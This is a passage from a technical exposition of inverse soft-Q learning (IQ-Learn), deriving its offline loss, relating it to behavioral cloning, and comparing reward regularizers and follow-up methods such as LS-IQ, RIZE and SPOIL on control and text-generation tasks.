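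The objective now depends on $\pi$ only through $V^\pi$, which is lower than the soft value $V$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\pi$ from the softmax of $Q$. Moving $\pi$ to the softmax therefore raises $V^\pi$ in every state, and this lowers the objective through the initial-state term. It also lowers the implicit reward. Let $\phi(x)=x-\frac{x^2}{4\alpha}$ be what a reward of $x$ contributes after the penalty. As long as $\phi$ is rising, a lower reward lowers the objective further, so the softmax is the best competing policy. Substituting it leaves an objective in $Q$ alone:

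$$\mathcal{J}(Q)=\mathbb{E}_E\Big[\phi\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\big)\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

Garg and colleagues prove that $\mathcal{J}$ is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. The proof assumes that $\phi$ never decreases, but this $\phi$ decreases once the reward exceeds $2\alpha$. They address this gap by showing that, at the solution, the slope of $\phi$ equals the learner's visit frequency divided by the expert's. That ratio can't be negative, so the solution lies where $\phi$ is not decreasing. This argument applies only at the solution, so it doesn't cover an optimizer that reaches larger rewards along the way. Concavity in $Q$ also doesn't make the objective concave in the weights of a neural network.

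With continuous actions, a separate policy network approximates the softmax of $Q$, and Garg and colleagues alternate between two updates. The first improves $Q$, using $V^\pi$ for the current policy network in place of $V$. The second moves the policy network toward the softmax of $Q$, using the standard soft actor-critic update. ValueDICE, an earlier method that also uses an inverse Bellman operator, instead trains the policy adversarially by following the gradient of the objective. That gradient can point away from the softmax where $\phi$ is decreasing.

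### Doing without the initial states

The objective $\mathcal{J}$ works offline in principle, because its first term requires only recorded transitions and its second requires only the states where demonstrations begin. But a small dataset has few of these starting states, one per demonstration, and Garg and colleagues found that the method overfitted when they estimated the second term from them.

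Their remedy is to use the telescoping identity in reverse. Since $V$ depends only on the state, the identity holds for the occupancy measure of *any* policy, including the expert's:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big]=\mathbb{E}_E\big[V(s)-\gamma V(s')\big].$$

Replacing the initial-state term with the right-hand side makes the next-state values cancel outside the penalty, because $\big[Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big]-\big[V(s)-\gamma V(s')\big]=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. With the sign flipped, so that lower is better, the offline loss is

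$$\mathcal{L}(Q)=-\mathbb{E}_E\big[Q(s,a)-V(s)\big]+\frac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_E\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\big)^2\Big].$$

Training is then short to describe:

1. Draw a small batch of recorded triples $(s,a,s')$.
2. Run the network on $s$ and $s'$ to get the Q-values of every action, and take the log-sum-exp of each set to get $V(s)$ and $V(s')$.
3. Compute the loss, with the one recorded next state standing in for the average over next states.
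4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss, and repeat.

After training, the policy is the softmax of $Q$, and the reward of a transition is $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$. In their offline tests, Garg and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 64 units and batches of 32 triples. They found no visible benefit from target networks, which deep inverse Q-learning relies on.

### Cloning with a penalty

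For a softmax policy, $Q(s,a)-V(s)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The first part of the offline loss is therefore the average of $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the expert's actions, which is the behavioral cloning loss. This part does not depend on the discount factor or the next state, so offline IQ-Learn uses the dynamics only through the penalty.

Without the penalty, the method is behavioral cloning and the reward is undetermined. Kang proves this for the original objective too, by showing that the unpenalized terms stay the same when any function of the state is added to $Q$. Two candidates in the two-state example show this. For the true Q-function, the expert's average reward minus the initial-state term is $0.137-0.549=-0.412$. If $Q$ is the log-probability of the expert's actions, the expert's average reward is $-0.412$ and the soft value of state 1 is zero, so the total is again $-0.412$. Only the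 penalty distinguishes these rewards, and it does so by their size, regardless of which is true.

The documentation of econirl, a software package of estimators from economics and inverse reinforcement learning, likewise describes IQ-Learn with a zero penalty as a pure likelihood method. It recommends the method for imitation and advises against using it to predict behavior in changed environments.

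Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrite the loss in terms of a policy and a state value. Up to a constant factor in the penalty, it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_E\Big[-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\sigma\big(\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the temperature and $V$ is in units of $\sigma$. This version shows something the original notation hides, which is that the temperature also sets the strength of the penalty. Garg and colleagues used an entropy weight of 0.01 offline, so for a given $\alpha$ the penalty counted for a hundredth of what it would at a temperature of one.

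A one-step problem shows how much this affects the policy. Suppose an expert chooses between two actions, taking one of them 75% of the time, and the episode then ends. Let the penalty be half the mean squared reward ($\alpha=\tfrac12$). Even with unlimited data, IQ-Learn at a temperature of 1 would predict that the expert takes the more common action only 64% of the time. At a temperature of 0.01, it would predict 74.8%, nearly the same as cloning.

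The policy moves toward choosing actions uniformly at random because the squared term is zero when the implicit reward is zero, and an agent with no reward maximizes only entropy. Garg and colleagues point out that their offline loss has the same form as conservative Q-learning, a method for offline reinforcement learning, with all rewards set to zero. Under this reading, the squared term penalizes errors in the soft Bellman equation with zero reward.

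If no state occurs twice in the data, which is typical with continuous states, the penalty need not change the best fit. If $Q$ is a table with a free entry for every state and action, we can set the value of each recorded action to zero and push the values of the other actions toward minus infinity. Then $V$ approaches zero in every recorded state, the probability of each recorded action approaches one, and the implicit reward of each recorded step approaches zero. A final state with no recorded action can also have a soft value of zero. Both parts of the loss approach zero, which is as low as they can go, and the policy repeats the recorded actions, as a cloned policy would. If IQ-Learn beats cloning on such data, the advantage must come from how the network generalizes between states or from the course of training.

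The reduction to cloning is exact only when $V$ is the log-sum-exp of $Q$. In the version for continuous actions, $Q(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$ exceeds the log-probability of the action under the softmax of $Q$ by the divergence between the policy network and that softmax. Offline, this version becomes penalized cloning only to the extent that the policy network matches the softmax.

### When the sum telescopes

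The step from initial states to expert transitions is exact for the expert's discounted occupancy measure. Real datasets usually differ from that measure.

One difference is in the weights. At $\gamma=0.99$, the last step of a 500-step episode should count for 0.7% as much as the first. Drawing batches uniformly from the file counts them equally. For $T$ equally weighted steps of one trajectory, the average is

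$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V(s_t)-\gamma V(s_{t+1})\big]=(1-\gamma)\,\bar V+\frac{\gamma}{T}\big[V(s_0)-V(s_T)\big],$$

where $\bar V$ is the mean value of the first $T$ states. In a long trajectory the last term is usually small, and what remains is the average value along the whole path, where the identity calls for the value at its start. It is as if episodes could begin anywhere on the expert's route.

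Truncated episodes cause a different problem. Even with the correct weights, the sum over a record that stops after $T$ steps is $(1-\gamma)\big[V(s_0)-\gamma^T V(s_T)\big]$. The term $\gamma^T V(s_T)$ is zero if the episode really ended and the absorbing state has a value of zero. If only the recording stopped, then at $\gamma=0.99$ the term is 37% of $V(s_T)$ after 100 steps and 0.7% after 500. Code that treats such a cutoff as a real ending replaces $V(s_T)$ with zero, which shifts the implicit reward of the last step by $\gamma V(s_T)$. Even for real endings, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, criticize IQ-Learn for assuming that absorbing states earn nothing, which can bias a learner toward or against ending the episode.

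Garg and colleagues' offline tests depart furthest from the identity because they use thinned demonstrations, keeping every 20th step in two of the tasks and every 5th step in the third. If each kept step retains its true next state, the value of that next state enters the sum with a minus sign, but the step that would cancel it is missing. The plus and minus terms would balance on average over many trajectories with randomly chosen starting points for the thinning, but they don't balance within a single trajectory. Using the next *kept* state would be worse. In the first two tasks it lies 20 steps ahead, so it would require a discount of $0.99^{20}$, about 0.82, and a reward that combines 20 steps.

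If all the Q-values in state 2 of the two-state example rise by $c$, then in a demonstration that goes Right twice, the reward of the first step falls by $0.5c$ and the reward of the second rises by $c$. With the correct weights of 0.5 and 0.25, these changes cancel. If both steps have a weight of one half, the expert's average reward rises by $0.25c$ while the initial-state term stays the same. Without a penalty, the initial-state version of the objective then improves without limit as $c$ grows. If thinning removes the second step, the average reward falls by $0.5c$, and the objective improves without limit as $c$ goes to minus infinity. A penalty stops the drift, but the level of the values in state 2 then depends on how the data were sampled. This may be part of the overfitting that Garg and colleagues observed with the initial-state term.

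The offline loss doesn't have this problem. For each recorded transition, $\gamma V(s')$ appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels regardless of the weights or how many steps are missing. Imperfect data therefore don't harm the cloning part of the loss. They do break the loss's connection to the original game, so the argument that the method matches the expert's occupancy measure doesn't apply to thinned demonstrations. For these, the offline loss has to be justified separately, as cloning with an unusual penalty.

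### Tests on fixed data

Garg and colleagues tested the offline method on three standard control tasks: CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Acrobot (swinging up a two-jointed arm) and LunarLander (landing a small spacecraft). The experts were agents trained with deep Q-learning. Each method learned from 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 thinned trajectories, drawn from a pool of 1,000. After training, the researchers ran each policy for 300 episodes in the simulator to measure its average return. They repeated everything with 10 random seeds.

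They compared IQ-Learn with four other methods:

- plain behavioral cloning;
- ValueDICE, adapted to discrete actions;
- EDM, which adds to cloning an explicit model of which states the expert visits;
- AVRIL, which estimates a probability distribution over rewards together with a policy.

IQ-Learn clearly outperformed all four on every task. With a single trajectory, it matched the expert on Acrobot and came close on CartPole. A fifth method, SQIL, gives expert transitions a reward of one and the learner's own transitions a reward of zero. It was not competitive offline.

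These three tasks are small, with a handful of possible actions each. The results that made the method well known are on harder tasks, where the learner had access to the environment. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), a theoretical paper on imitation through learned values, distinguishes methods that use only a fixed dataset from those that can also collect trajectories without seeing rewards. IQ-Learn has a version of each kind, and its results on MuJoCo (simulated walking and running robots) and Atari games come from the second. On the hardest MuJoCo task, a humanoid, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 after one demonstration, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 645 for ValueDICE. On Atari, with 20 demonstrations, its scores, adjusted for those of random play and the expert, were three to seven times those of earlier methods. These results are not evidence about learning from a fixed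 dataset, and neither is the Loop MDP, the toy example in which IQ-Learn recovers from a state the expert never visited and cloning doesn't.

In the online version, Garg and colleagues estimate the initial-state term from a mixture of transitions, half from the expert and half from the learner's own experience. This would make no difference with exact averages, since the telescoping identity holds for any policy, but with finite samples the learner's transitions add states missing from the demonstrations. For MuJoCo, Garg and colleagues also apply the reward penalty to the learner's states. Al-Hafez and colleagues note that this departs from the derivation, because the penalty then depends on the policy and the softmax of $Q$ is no longer the exact solution of the inner problem.

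The MuJoCo and Atari runs also used complete demonstrations. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) later reported results for IQ-Learn on MuJoCo with only one in ten expert steps. IQ-Learn scored 60 on Hopper, 8 on Walker, 5 on Ant and 4 on HalfCheetah, while the paper's own method averaged 96 on the same scale. Other differences in the setup may account for part of the drop, but good results with complete trajectories don't guarantee similar performance when steps are removed.

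### Would a better clone do as well?

Garg and colleagues attribute IQ-Learn's offline advantage to its use of the dynamics, and support this with an ablation. They trained IQ-Learn offline on one CartPole trajectory, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with a discount factor of zero. Training was stable and converged at 0.99, but at zero it was unstable and the return fell sharply as training went on.

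The cloning term in the offline loss doesn't contain $\gamma$, so setting $\gamma$ to zero only changes the penalty from the square of $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$ to the square of $Q(s,a)$. The ablation therefore shows only that, with the same cloning term, penalizing the implicit reward works much better than penalizing the Q-value. It doesn't test whether an ordinary regularizer that uses no information about the dynamics would have worked as well.

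Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) ran such a test for ValueDICE in *Rethinking ValueDice*. Using one complete trajectory and no environment, they reproduced its published advantage over cloning on MuJoCo. The clone did well early in training and then got worse, which is a sign of overfitting. After they added a little weight decay (a penalty on the network's squared weights), the clone nearly matched the expert and performed about as well as ValueDICE. ValueDICE already had its own regularizer, and did poorly without it. With $\gamma=0$, ValueDICE could still beat the unregularized clone, so its advantage there can't have come from the dynamics.

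Li and colleagues also prove that when $\gamma=0$ and the policy is a table, copying the expert's observed action frequencies is an optimal solution to ValueDICE's offline objective. They prove that copying these frequencies is the only optimal solution for a related method that matches occupancy measures directly, given one trajectory of fixed length. They attribute this to offline objectives giving no guidance in states missing from the data. They also cite a known lower bound showing that, in the worst case, no offline method can do substantially better than cloning with the same number of demonstrations. None of these results is specifically about IQ-Learn, but the free-table argument above leads to the same conclusion for its loss when no state repeats.

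A clone with weight decay might still not have matched IQ-Learn on CartPole, because the demonstrations there were thinned to one step in 20. MuJoCo tasks are nearly deterministic and start from similar states, so a clone that reproduces a complete demonstration stays too close to the recorded path for errors to compound. With thinned demonstrations, the clone has to infer the actions for the missing steps, and weight decay may help less with that.

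Later evidence somewhat favors IQ-Learn. In *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) reran the same three tasks on Garg and colleagues' data, thinned to the same degree. They scored the best policy each method found, so a clone that got worse late in training would have kept its earlier, better score. Their own method, SPOIL, did about as well as IQ-Learn and better than cloning. Overfitting late in training is therefore unlikely to fully explain IQ-Learn's advantage over cloning.

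Wulfmeier and colleagues tested offline IQ-Learn on text generation, where a state is the text so far and an action adds the next token (a word or part of a word). They trained language models on fixed datasets, first with a short phase of cloning alone and then with the penalty added. Offline IQ-Learn did slightly better than cloning on summarization and school mathematics problems, with the clearest gains in mathematics, and its outputs were more varied. In both sets of experiments, the penalty seems to help the policy, but less than the MuJoCo and Atari results might suggest.

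### A guarantee for a different algorithm

Despite its title, *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* proves nothing about how well IQ-Learn performs. Its guarantees are for SPOIL, which starts from nearly the same game. Without entropy and without a reward penalty, the telescoping identity turns the game's objective into

$$L(\pi,Q)=\mathbb{E}_E\Big[Q(s,a)-\sum_b\pi(b\mid s)\,Q(s,b)\Big].$$

If $Q$ is the policy's own ordinary Q-function under the true reward, $L$ equals the amount by which the expert's average reward exceeds the policy's. That Q-function is unknown, but if $L$ is small for every Q-function in a class that contains it, the policy must be nearly as good as the expert. SPOIL therefore looks for a policy that makes the largest value of $L$ over this class small. In each round, it finds the Q-function that maximizes $L$ for the current policy, then multiplies the policy's action probabilities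 by the exponential of a small multiple of that Q-function.

IQ-Learn solves the game in the other order, finding the best policy for each $Q$ and then searching over $Q$. Moulin and colleagues argue that the resulting function of $Q$ can be far from smooth, which is why IQ-Learn depends so heavily on regularization. They also see no clear way to derive a performance guarantee from it. The case with no entropy term supports their concern. The best response to $Q$ is then to take the action with the highest value, so the objective becomes $\mathbb{E}_E\big[Q(s,a)-\max_b Q(s,b)\big]$. This is never positive, and it reaches its maximum of zero when $Q$ is zero everywhere, which gives no information about what to do. The entropy term prevents this by turning the objective into the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, which is low for the uniform policy that a zero $Q$ produces.

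SPOIL's guarantee holds for any expert, even one who is not Boltzmann-rational or is inconsistent over time. It requires the Q-function of every policy to be a weighted sum of $d$ known features. The number of samples needed for an average error of $\varepsilon$ then grows in proportion to $d/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the discount. For more general classes of Q-functions, the number of samples grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, and each round requires an optimization that may be hard to solve.

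Moulin and colleagues compare SPOIL with cloning in a random environment with 500 states, 1,000 actions and 7 features. One expert had a simple policy based on those features, and the other was a neural network trained to imitate the first. SPOIL did well with both experts. Cloning did much worse with the second, because it had to learn a more complicated policy class. They expect cloning to do better than SPOIL when the expert is simple and the environment is complicated.

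SPOIL doesn't replace IQ-Learn as a way to recover rewards, though. It chooses each Q-function to make the current policy look as bad as possible next to the expert, which doesn't ensure that the Q-function estimates the expert's own values. Applying the inverse Bellman equation to one of these Q-functions would give a reward that is useful for criticizing that policy but may not be what the expert wanted.

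## Reward regularizers and what they select

Without its penalty, offline inverse soft-Q learning is behavioral cloning, which does not determine the level of Q in each state. The level drifts depending on the initial weights and batch noise, and the implicit reward drifts with it. If every Q-value in one state rises by 5, the reward rises by 5 for every step out of that state and falls by $5\gamma$ for every step into it. A penalty on the reward limits this drift and can also select one reward from the shaping family.

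### Bounded, smooth or small rewards

Garg and colleagues consider three properties one might want in a reward: a limited range, smoothness, and a small mean square. Each property gives the game between reward and policy a different measure of how far the policy's occupancy measure $\rho$ is from the expert's, $\rho_E$. This distance is the largest gap that the reward can create between the expert's average reward and the policy's.

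If the reward must stay between $-R$ and $R$, the gap between the expert's and the learner's expected reward is largest when the reward is $R$ wherever the expert goes more often than the learner, and $-R$ elsewhere. That gap is $R\sum|\rho_E-\rho|$, or $2R$ times the total variation distance. If the reward may change by at most $K$ per unit of distance between state-action pairs, the largest gap is $K$ times the Wasserstein-1 distance, the least work (mass times distance) needed to reshape one distribution into the other. With the squared penalty $\frac{1}{4\alpha}\mathbb{E}_E[r^2]$, the largest gap after subtracting the penalty is $\alpha$ times the chi-squared divergence, the expert's average of $(1-\rho/\rho_E)^2$.

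The squared penalty is added directly to the loss. To encourage smoothness, Garg and colleagues use a gradient penalty, which discourages steep slopes. To limit the reward's range, they bound the Q-function instead, passing its output through a tanh so that its magnitude can't exceed $(R+\log n)/(1-\gamma)$, where $n$ is the number of actions. Every reward within the range has a Q-function within this bound, but many Q-functions within the bound imply rewards outside the range. With $R=\tfrac12$, two actions and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound on Q is 119, so a Q-function that drops from the top of its range to the bottom between one state and the next implies a reward of over 200.

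Even an exact bound on the reward would limit the drift without selecting a reward, because it does not penalize any reward within the bound. In the two-state example, if rewards must lie between $-2$ and 2, the shaping family still contains rewards that fit the expert perfectly and give Right in state 2 any value from $-0.90$ to 2. A limit of 1 would exclude the true reward, which is 1.10. A smoothness limit also restricts rewards without selecting one, and it requires a sensible distance between states, which exists for joint angles but not for every kind of state.

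Garg and colleagues found the Wasserstein and chi-squared versions more effective than total variation. The Wasserstein version was harder to stabilize on complex tasks, so they used chi-squared for all their MuJoCo and Atari results.

### The reward at the solution

The squared penalty leads to a simple formula for the reward. Fix a policy with occupancy measure $\rho$. The reward of a single state-action pair then contributes

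$$\rho_E\Big(r-\frac{r^2}{4\alpha}\Big)-\rho\,r$$

to the objective. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\rho_E\big(1-\frac{r}{2\alpha}\big)=\rho$, and therefore

$$r(s,a)=2\alpha\Big(1-\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)}\Big).$$

The reward is positive where the learner goes less often than the expert, negative where it goes more often, and zero where the two match.

A learner that matched the expert exactly would recover a reward of zero everywhere. But a learner with zero reward acts uniformly at random, so it can match the expert exactly only if the expert does too. For any other expert, the entropy bonus keeps the learner slightly more random than the expert, and the recovered reward measures the remaining mismatch.

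In the earlier one-step problem, the expert takes the common action 75% of the time, and the learner, with $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and a temperature of 1, takes it 64% of the time. The learner therefore takes the common action 0.855 times as often as the expert and the rare action 1.435 times as often, so the formula gives rewards of $0.145$ and $-0.435$. Their difference, 0.58, is about half the log-odds of the expert's choice, $\ln 3=1.10$. With a penalty a hundred times weaker ($\alpha=50$), the learner takes the common action 74.8% of the time. The mismatch almost disappears, but the formula now multiplies it by 100 instead of 1, giving rewards of $0.27$ and $-0.82$, which differ by 1.09. As the penalty weakens further, the rewards approach finite limits that differ by exactly $\ln3$.

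A recovered reward of zero means that the learner visits a state-action pair as often as the expert does, not that the expert is indifferent to it.

Other divergences give other formulas. Garg and colleagues list several, which the table writes in terms of the ratio $t=\rho/\rho_E$.

| Divergence | Reward at the solution | Reward at an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared ($\alpha=1$) | $2(1-t)$ | 0 |
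| Jensen–Shannon | $\log\tfrac12(1+1/t)$ | 0 |
| Squared Hellinger | $1/\sqrt t-1$ | 0 |
| Reverse Kullback–Leibler, original form | $-1-\log t$ | −1 |
| Reverse Kullback–Leibler, modified form | $-\log t$ | 0 |

Garg and colleagues compared these regularizers offline on LunarLander, with one expert trajectory and ten random seeds. Chi-squared, Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger did about equally well, and the original Kullback–Leibler form did worse. The modified form, which measures the same divergence through a different formula, closed most of the gap. Garg and colleagues suggest only that the original form may put the best Q-function for each policy in an awkward place. Another possible reason, based on the last column, is that the original form pulls the reward of every step toward $-1$. In a task whose episodes end, a constant negative reward per step favors finishing early. The ablation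 doesn't include total variation or Wasserstein, so it can't be used to rank the three penalties that Garg and colleagues recommend.

### The smallest reward in the two-state example

As the squared penalty weakens, the learner's policy approaches the expert's, and the recovered reward approaches the member of the shaping family that has the smallest mean square on the expert's data. We can compute this reward by hand for the two-state example.

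Episodes start in state 1 and $\gamma=0.5$, so the expert's discounted visits are $\tfrac16$ for Left and $\tfrac13$ for Right in state 1, and $\tfrac1{24}$ for Left and $\tfrac18$ for Right in state 2. (The remaining third belongs to the end of the episode, where the reward is fixed at zero.) The family has two free numbers, $V(1)$ and $V(2)$:

$$\begin{aligned}r(1,\text{Left})&=V(1)-1.099, & r(1,\text{Right})&=V(1)-0.5\,V(2)-0.405,\\ r(2,\text{Left})&=V(2)-1.386, & r(2,\text{Right})&=V(2)-0.288.\end{aligned}$$

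Square these rewards, weight them by the visits, and set the derivative with respect to each free number to zero. The condition for $V(1)$ is that the expert's average reward in state 1 is zero. For $V(2)$, the expert's average reward in state 2 must equal the reward of the step that leads there, Right in state 1. In numbers,

$$V(1)-\tfrac13V(2)=0.6365,\qquad 1.5\,V(2)-V(1)=0.1569,$$

so $V(1)=0.863$ and $V(2)=0.680$. The first two rows of the table compare the resulting reward with the truth.

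| | 1, Left | 1, Right | 2, Left | 2, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.099 |
| Smallest, weighted by discounted visits | −0.235 | 0.118 | −0.706 | 0.392 |
| Smallest, weighted by undiscounted visits | −0.254 | 0.127 | −0.761 | 0.338 |
| Smallest, if half the episodes start in state 2 | −0.264 | 0.132 | −0.791 | 0.308 |

The true reward is a single prize, but the squared penalty spreads it over all four actions because several small numbers have a lower mean square than one large one. The mean square is 0.054 for the selected reward and 0.151 for the true one. The selected reward is right only about the difference between the actions in state 2, which is the same for every reward in the family. If the dynamics changed so that Right in state 1 reached state 2 only half the time, the selected reward would predict that the expert goes Right 63% of the time, compared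 with the true figure of 59%.

Preferring the smallest reward that explains the behavior has some appeal as a form of Occam's razor, but the result depends on how one measures size. By average absolute value, the true reward (0.137) is smaller than the selected one (0.157). The true reward is also exactly the same size as the reward that makes Right worth zero in both states, which has the prize in neither place.

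The last two rows of the table show that the recovered reward also depends on how the steps are weighted. The expert's preferences and policy are the same in all three computations, and only the weights change. Drawing batches uniformly from the file, as most code does, weights steps by undiscounted visits and lowers the reward of Right in state 2 from 0.392 to 0.338. Starting half the episodes in state 2 lowers it to 0.308. Data from two hospitals with identical doctors but different patients could therefore give different rewards for the same treatment in the same state.

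### Least squares as a definition

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, by Belomestny, Naumov, Rubtsov and Samsonov, defines the reward to be estimated as the member of the shaping family with the smallest mean square, weighted by the expert's undiscounted long-run visit frequencies. These weights require a process that never terminates, because an absorbing end state would eventually receive all the weight.

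Each function of states and actions can be treated as a vector whose squared length is its mean square over the expert's visits. The shaping terms form a subspace, and the selected reward is $\log\pi$ times the temperature, minus the projection of that product onto the subspace. The potential is unique because a shaping term is always at least $1-\gamma$ times as long as the potential that generates it, so two different potentials can't produce the same term.

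A projection can't make a vector longer, so computing the reward by projection doesn't amplify errors in the estimated log-probabilities. The paper uses this to prove that the mean squared error of the reward is bounded by two terms, up to constants and logarithms. One is the error of the best policy in the analyst's model class. The other increases with the complexity of the class and the time the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting state, and is inversely proportional to the number of recorded steps. The proof requires every policy in the class to give each action at least some fixed probability, which rules out experts who never take certain actions.

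For Q-functions with smoothness $\beta$ on a $d$-dimensional state space, the squared error falls as $N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, where $N$ is the number of steps. With $\beta=2$ and $d=4$, halving the squared error takes four times the data. The paper also proves a lower bound with the same exponent. These results assume that one can compute the projection exactly. When the transition probabilities are unknown, the paper approximates them with a finite set of basis functions and solves the resulting equations with two updates that run at different speeds.

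All these guarantees concern the distance to the selected reward, which can be far from the true one. In a process that never ends, a constant is a shaping term, so the selected reward has no constant component and averages zero over the expert's visits. It therefore cannot show whether a taxi driver likes or dislikes driving overall.

### Penalizing the learner's steps as well

The reward $r=2\alpha(1-\rho/\rho_E)$ is at most $2\alpha$ but has no lower bound. If the learner visits a state-action pair 100 times as often as the expert, the reward is $-198\alpha$, and on pairs the expert never visits, no penalty stops the reward from falling indefinitely. Garg and colleagues dealt with the resulting instability on MuJoCo by penalizing the reward on the learner's steps too. Al-Hafez and colleagues analyze the effect of this change in LS-IQ.

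Suppose half the weight of the penalty falls on the expert's steps and half on the learner's, with strength $c$. A state-action pair now contributes

$$\rho_E\Big(r-\frac c2r^2\Big)-\rho\Big(r+\frac c2r^2\Big),$$

and the best reward is

$$r=\frac1c\cdot\frac{\rho_E-\rho}{\rho_E+\rho}.$$

The reward lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. The policy then minimizes the chi-squared divergence between the expert and an equal mixture of expert and learner. This divergence is also bounded.

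Completing the squares gives a second reading. Up to constants, the objective equals

$$-\frac c2\Big(\mathbb{E}_E\big[(r-\tfrac1c)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(r+\tfrac1c)^2\big]\Big)$$

minus the entropy. Fitting Q is therefore a regression in which the implicit reward should be $1/c$ on the expert's steps and $-1/c$ on the learner's. Written out with $r=Q-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, each term is the squared error in the soft Bellman equation for a fixed reward. So the method is close to SQIL. The regression also makes plain what kind of quantity the implicit reward is: a score for telling expert steps from learner steps, which goes to zero once they look alike.

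Al-Hafez and colleagues then deliberately depart from the derivation by using a fixed target for Q on the expert's data. The target is $\frac{1}{c(1-\gamma)}$, the Q-value if every expert step earned $1/c$ forever, which is 200 for $c=\tfrac12$ and $\gamma=0.99$. Without it, recordings of a cyclic task such as walking, cut off after a fixed number of steps, would leave the scale of Q undetermined. They also clip the targets on the learner's data to the range of possible Q-values. They justify the fixed target only by intuition, but it improved performance significantly in their ablations. The extra networks they had added to correct the policy update made little difference. With 1 to 25 demonstrations on simulated robots, LS-IQ matched or outperformed the other methods they tested, including IQ-Learn.

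The fixed target harms reward recovery. If the expert's actions are the best in their states, the implicit reward on every expert step approaches $1/c$ as the network approaches the target, so the differences between steps disappear.

### What an ending is worth

The mixture view also explains the bias caused by IQ-Learn assigning absorbing states a value of zero. The learner gains by staying alive as long as possible if rewards before the end are mostly positive (survival bias), and by ending the episode quickly if they are mostly negative (termination bias). Al-Hafez and colleagues credit Kostrikov and coauthors with identifying this problem in adversarial methods in 2019.

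With $c=\tfrac12$ and $\gamma=0.99$, each learner step has a target reward of $-2$, so a long episode of such steps has a return of nearly $-200$. A crash that ends the episode gives $-2$ once and nothing afterwards, so crashing has a much higher return, even if the expert never does it. LS-IQ instead gives the absorbing state its target reward $r_A$ at every step forever, so its value is $r_A/(1-\gamma)$, which is $-200$ after a learner's step and $+200$ after an expert's.

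Al-Hafez and colleagues demonstrate the correction on a task where a point must reach a green area in the middle of a plane while avoiding a red area that ends the episode. The agent reached the goal consistently with the corrected value, but not with IQ-Learn's zero value. They suspect the same bias caused the poor results of one version of IQ-Learn on Hopper, Walker and their own Atlas robot. Episodes can end early in those environments, whereas on Ant and HalfCheetah they almost always run for a fixed number of steps.

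The corrected value is still a guess about what the end of an episode means. In *RAPID*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a drone to fly through forests at about 7 meters per second with a version of LS-IQ. Episodes ended when the drone reached its goal or hit something. With target rewards of $+2$ and $-2$ for the absorbing states, training was unstable because the drone could get a high reward for reaching a terminal state dangerously close to an obstacle. They changed the targets to 0 and $-2$ and computed the terminal values with a formula instead of learning them. In the densest simulated forest, with the goal 60 meters away, the drone flew 40 meters on average, compared with 19 for plain LS-IQ. The two methods otherwise used the same network and settings, so the design choice about how to treat terminal states accounted for the difference.

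Interpreting the implicit reward requires knowing what value the code assigned to the end of an episode. In the two-state example, three of the four actions end the episode. If that value is $u$ instead of zero and the Q-values stay the same, the implicit reward of each of these three actions falls by $0.5u$. LS-IQ's convention for expert steps would make $u=4$ here (with $c=\tfrac12$), which would lower each of these rewards by 2 and make the expert appear to dislike ending the episode more.

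### Targets that move

Fixed targets treat all tasks alike. Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025), in *RIZE*, replace them with two numbers that adapt during training, $\lambda_E$ for the expert's steps and $\lambda_\pi$ for the learner's. They keep the original reward terms of the game and penalize

$$c\Big(\mathbb{E}_E\big[(r-\lambda_E)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(r-\lambda_\pi)^2\big]\Big),$$

while each target moves toward the current average reward of its own group. For a fixed policy, the best reward is

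$$r=\frac{1}{2c}\cdot\frac{\rho_E-\rho}{\rho_E+\rho}+\frac{\rho_E\lambda_E+\rho\lambda_\pi}{\rho_E+\rho}.$$

It stays within $\frac1{2c}$ of the range between the two targets, and in the experiments the measured rewards did stay inside this band.

When the learner matches the expert, the first term vanishes, the targets meet, and the reward equals their common value at every step. The formula doesn't determine that value. Karimi and Ebadzadeh start the expert's target at 10 and the learner's at 5. If the learner already matches the expert and the targets are updated with plain gradient steps, they meet at 7.5 when both move at the same rate, and near 5.5 when the learner's target moves ten times more slowly. On three of its robots, the paper uses equal rates with ten demonstrations and the slower learner rate with three. An analyst who compared the two rewards could mistake the effect of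 a learning rate for a stronger preference.

RIZE did well at imitation, and was the only method tested that solved the humanoid task, with only three demonstrations. The adaptive targets helped. In an earlier version of the paper, Karimi and Ebadzadeh set one of the two targets to zero on the Ant task. Keeping only the expert's target worked better than keeping only the learner's, but neither version consistently reached the expert's level, and both got worse as training went on. The critic, which predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of their mean, also helped. With an ordinary Q-network in its place, RIZE no longer matched the expert on the humanoid task.

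### Without learner data

LS-IQ and RIZE both collect new steps from the learner's policy throughout training, and Karimi and Ebadzadeh leave the offline case to future work. With a fixed set of demonstrations, the mixture penalty becomes a penalty on only the expert's steps, and the lower bound on the reward is lost.

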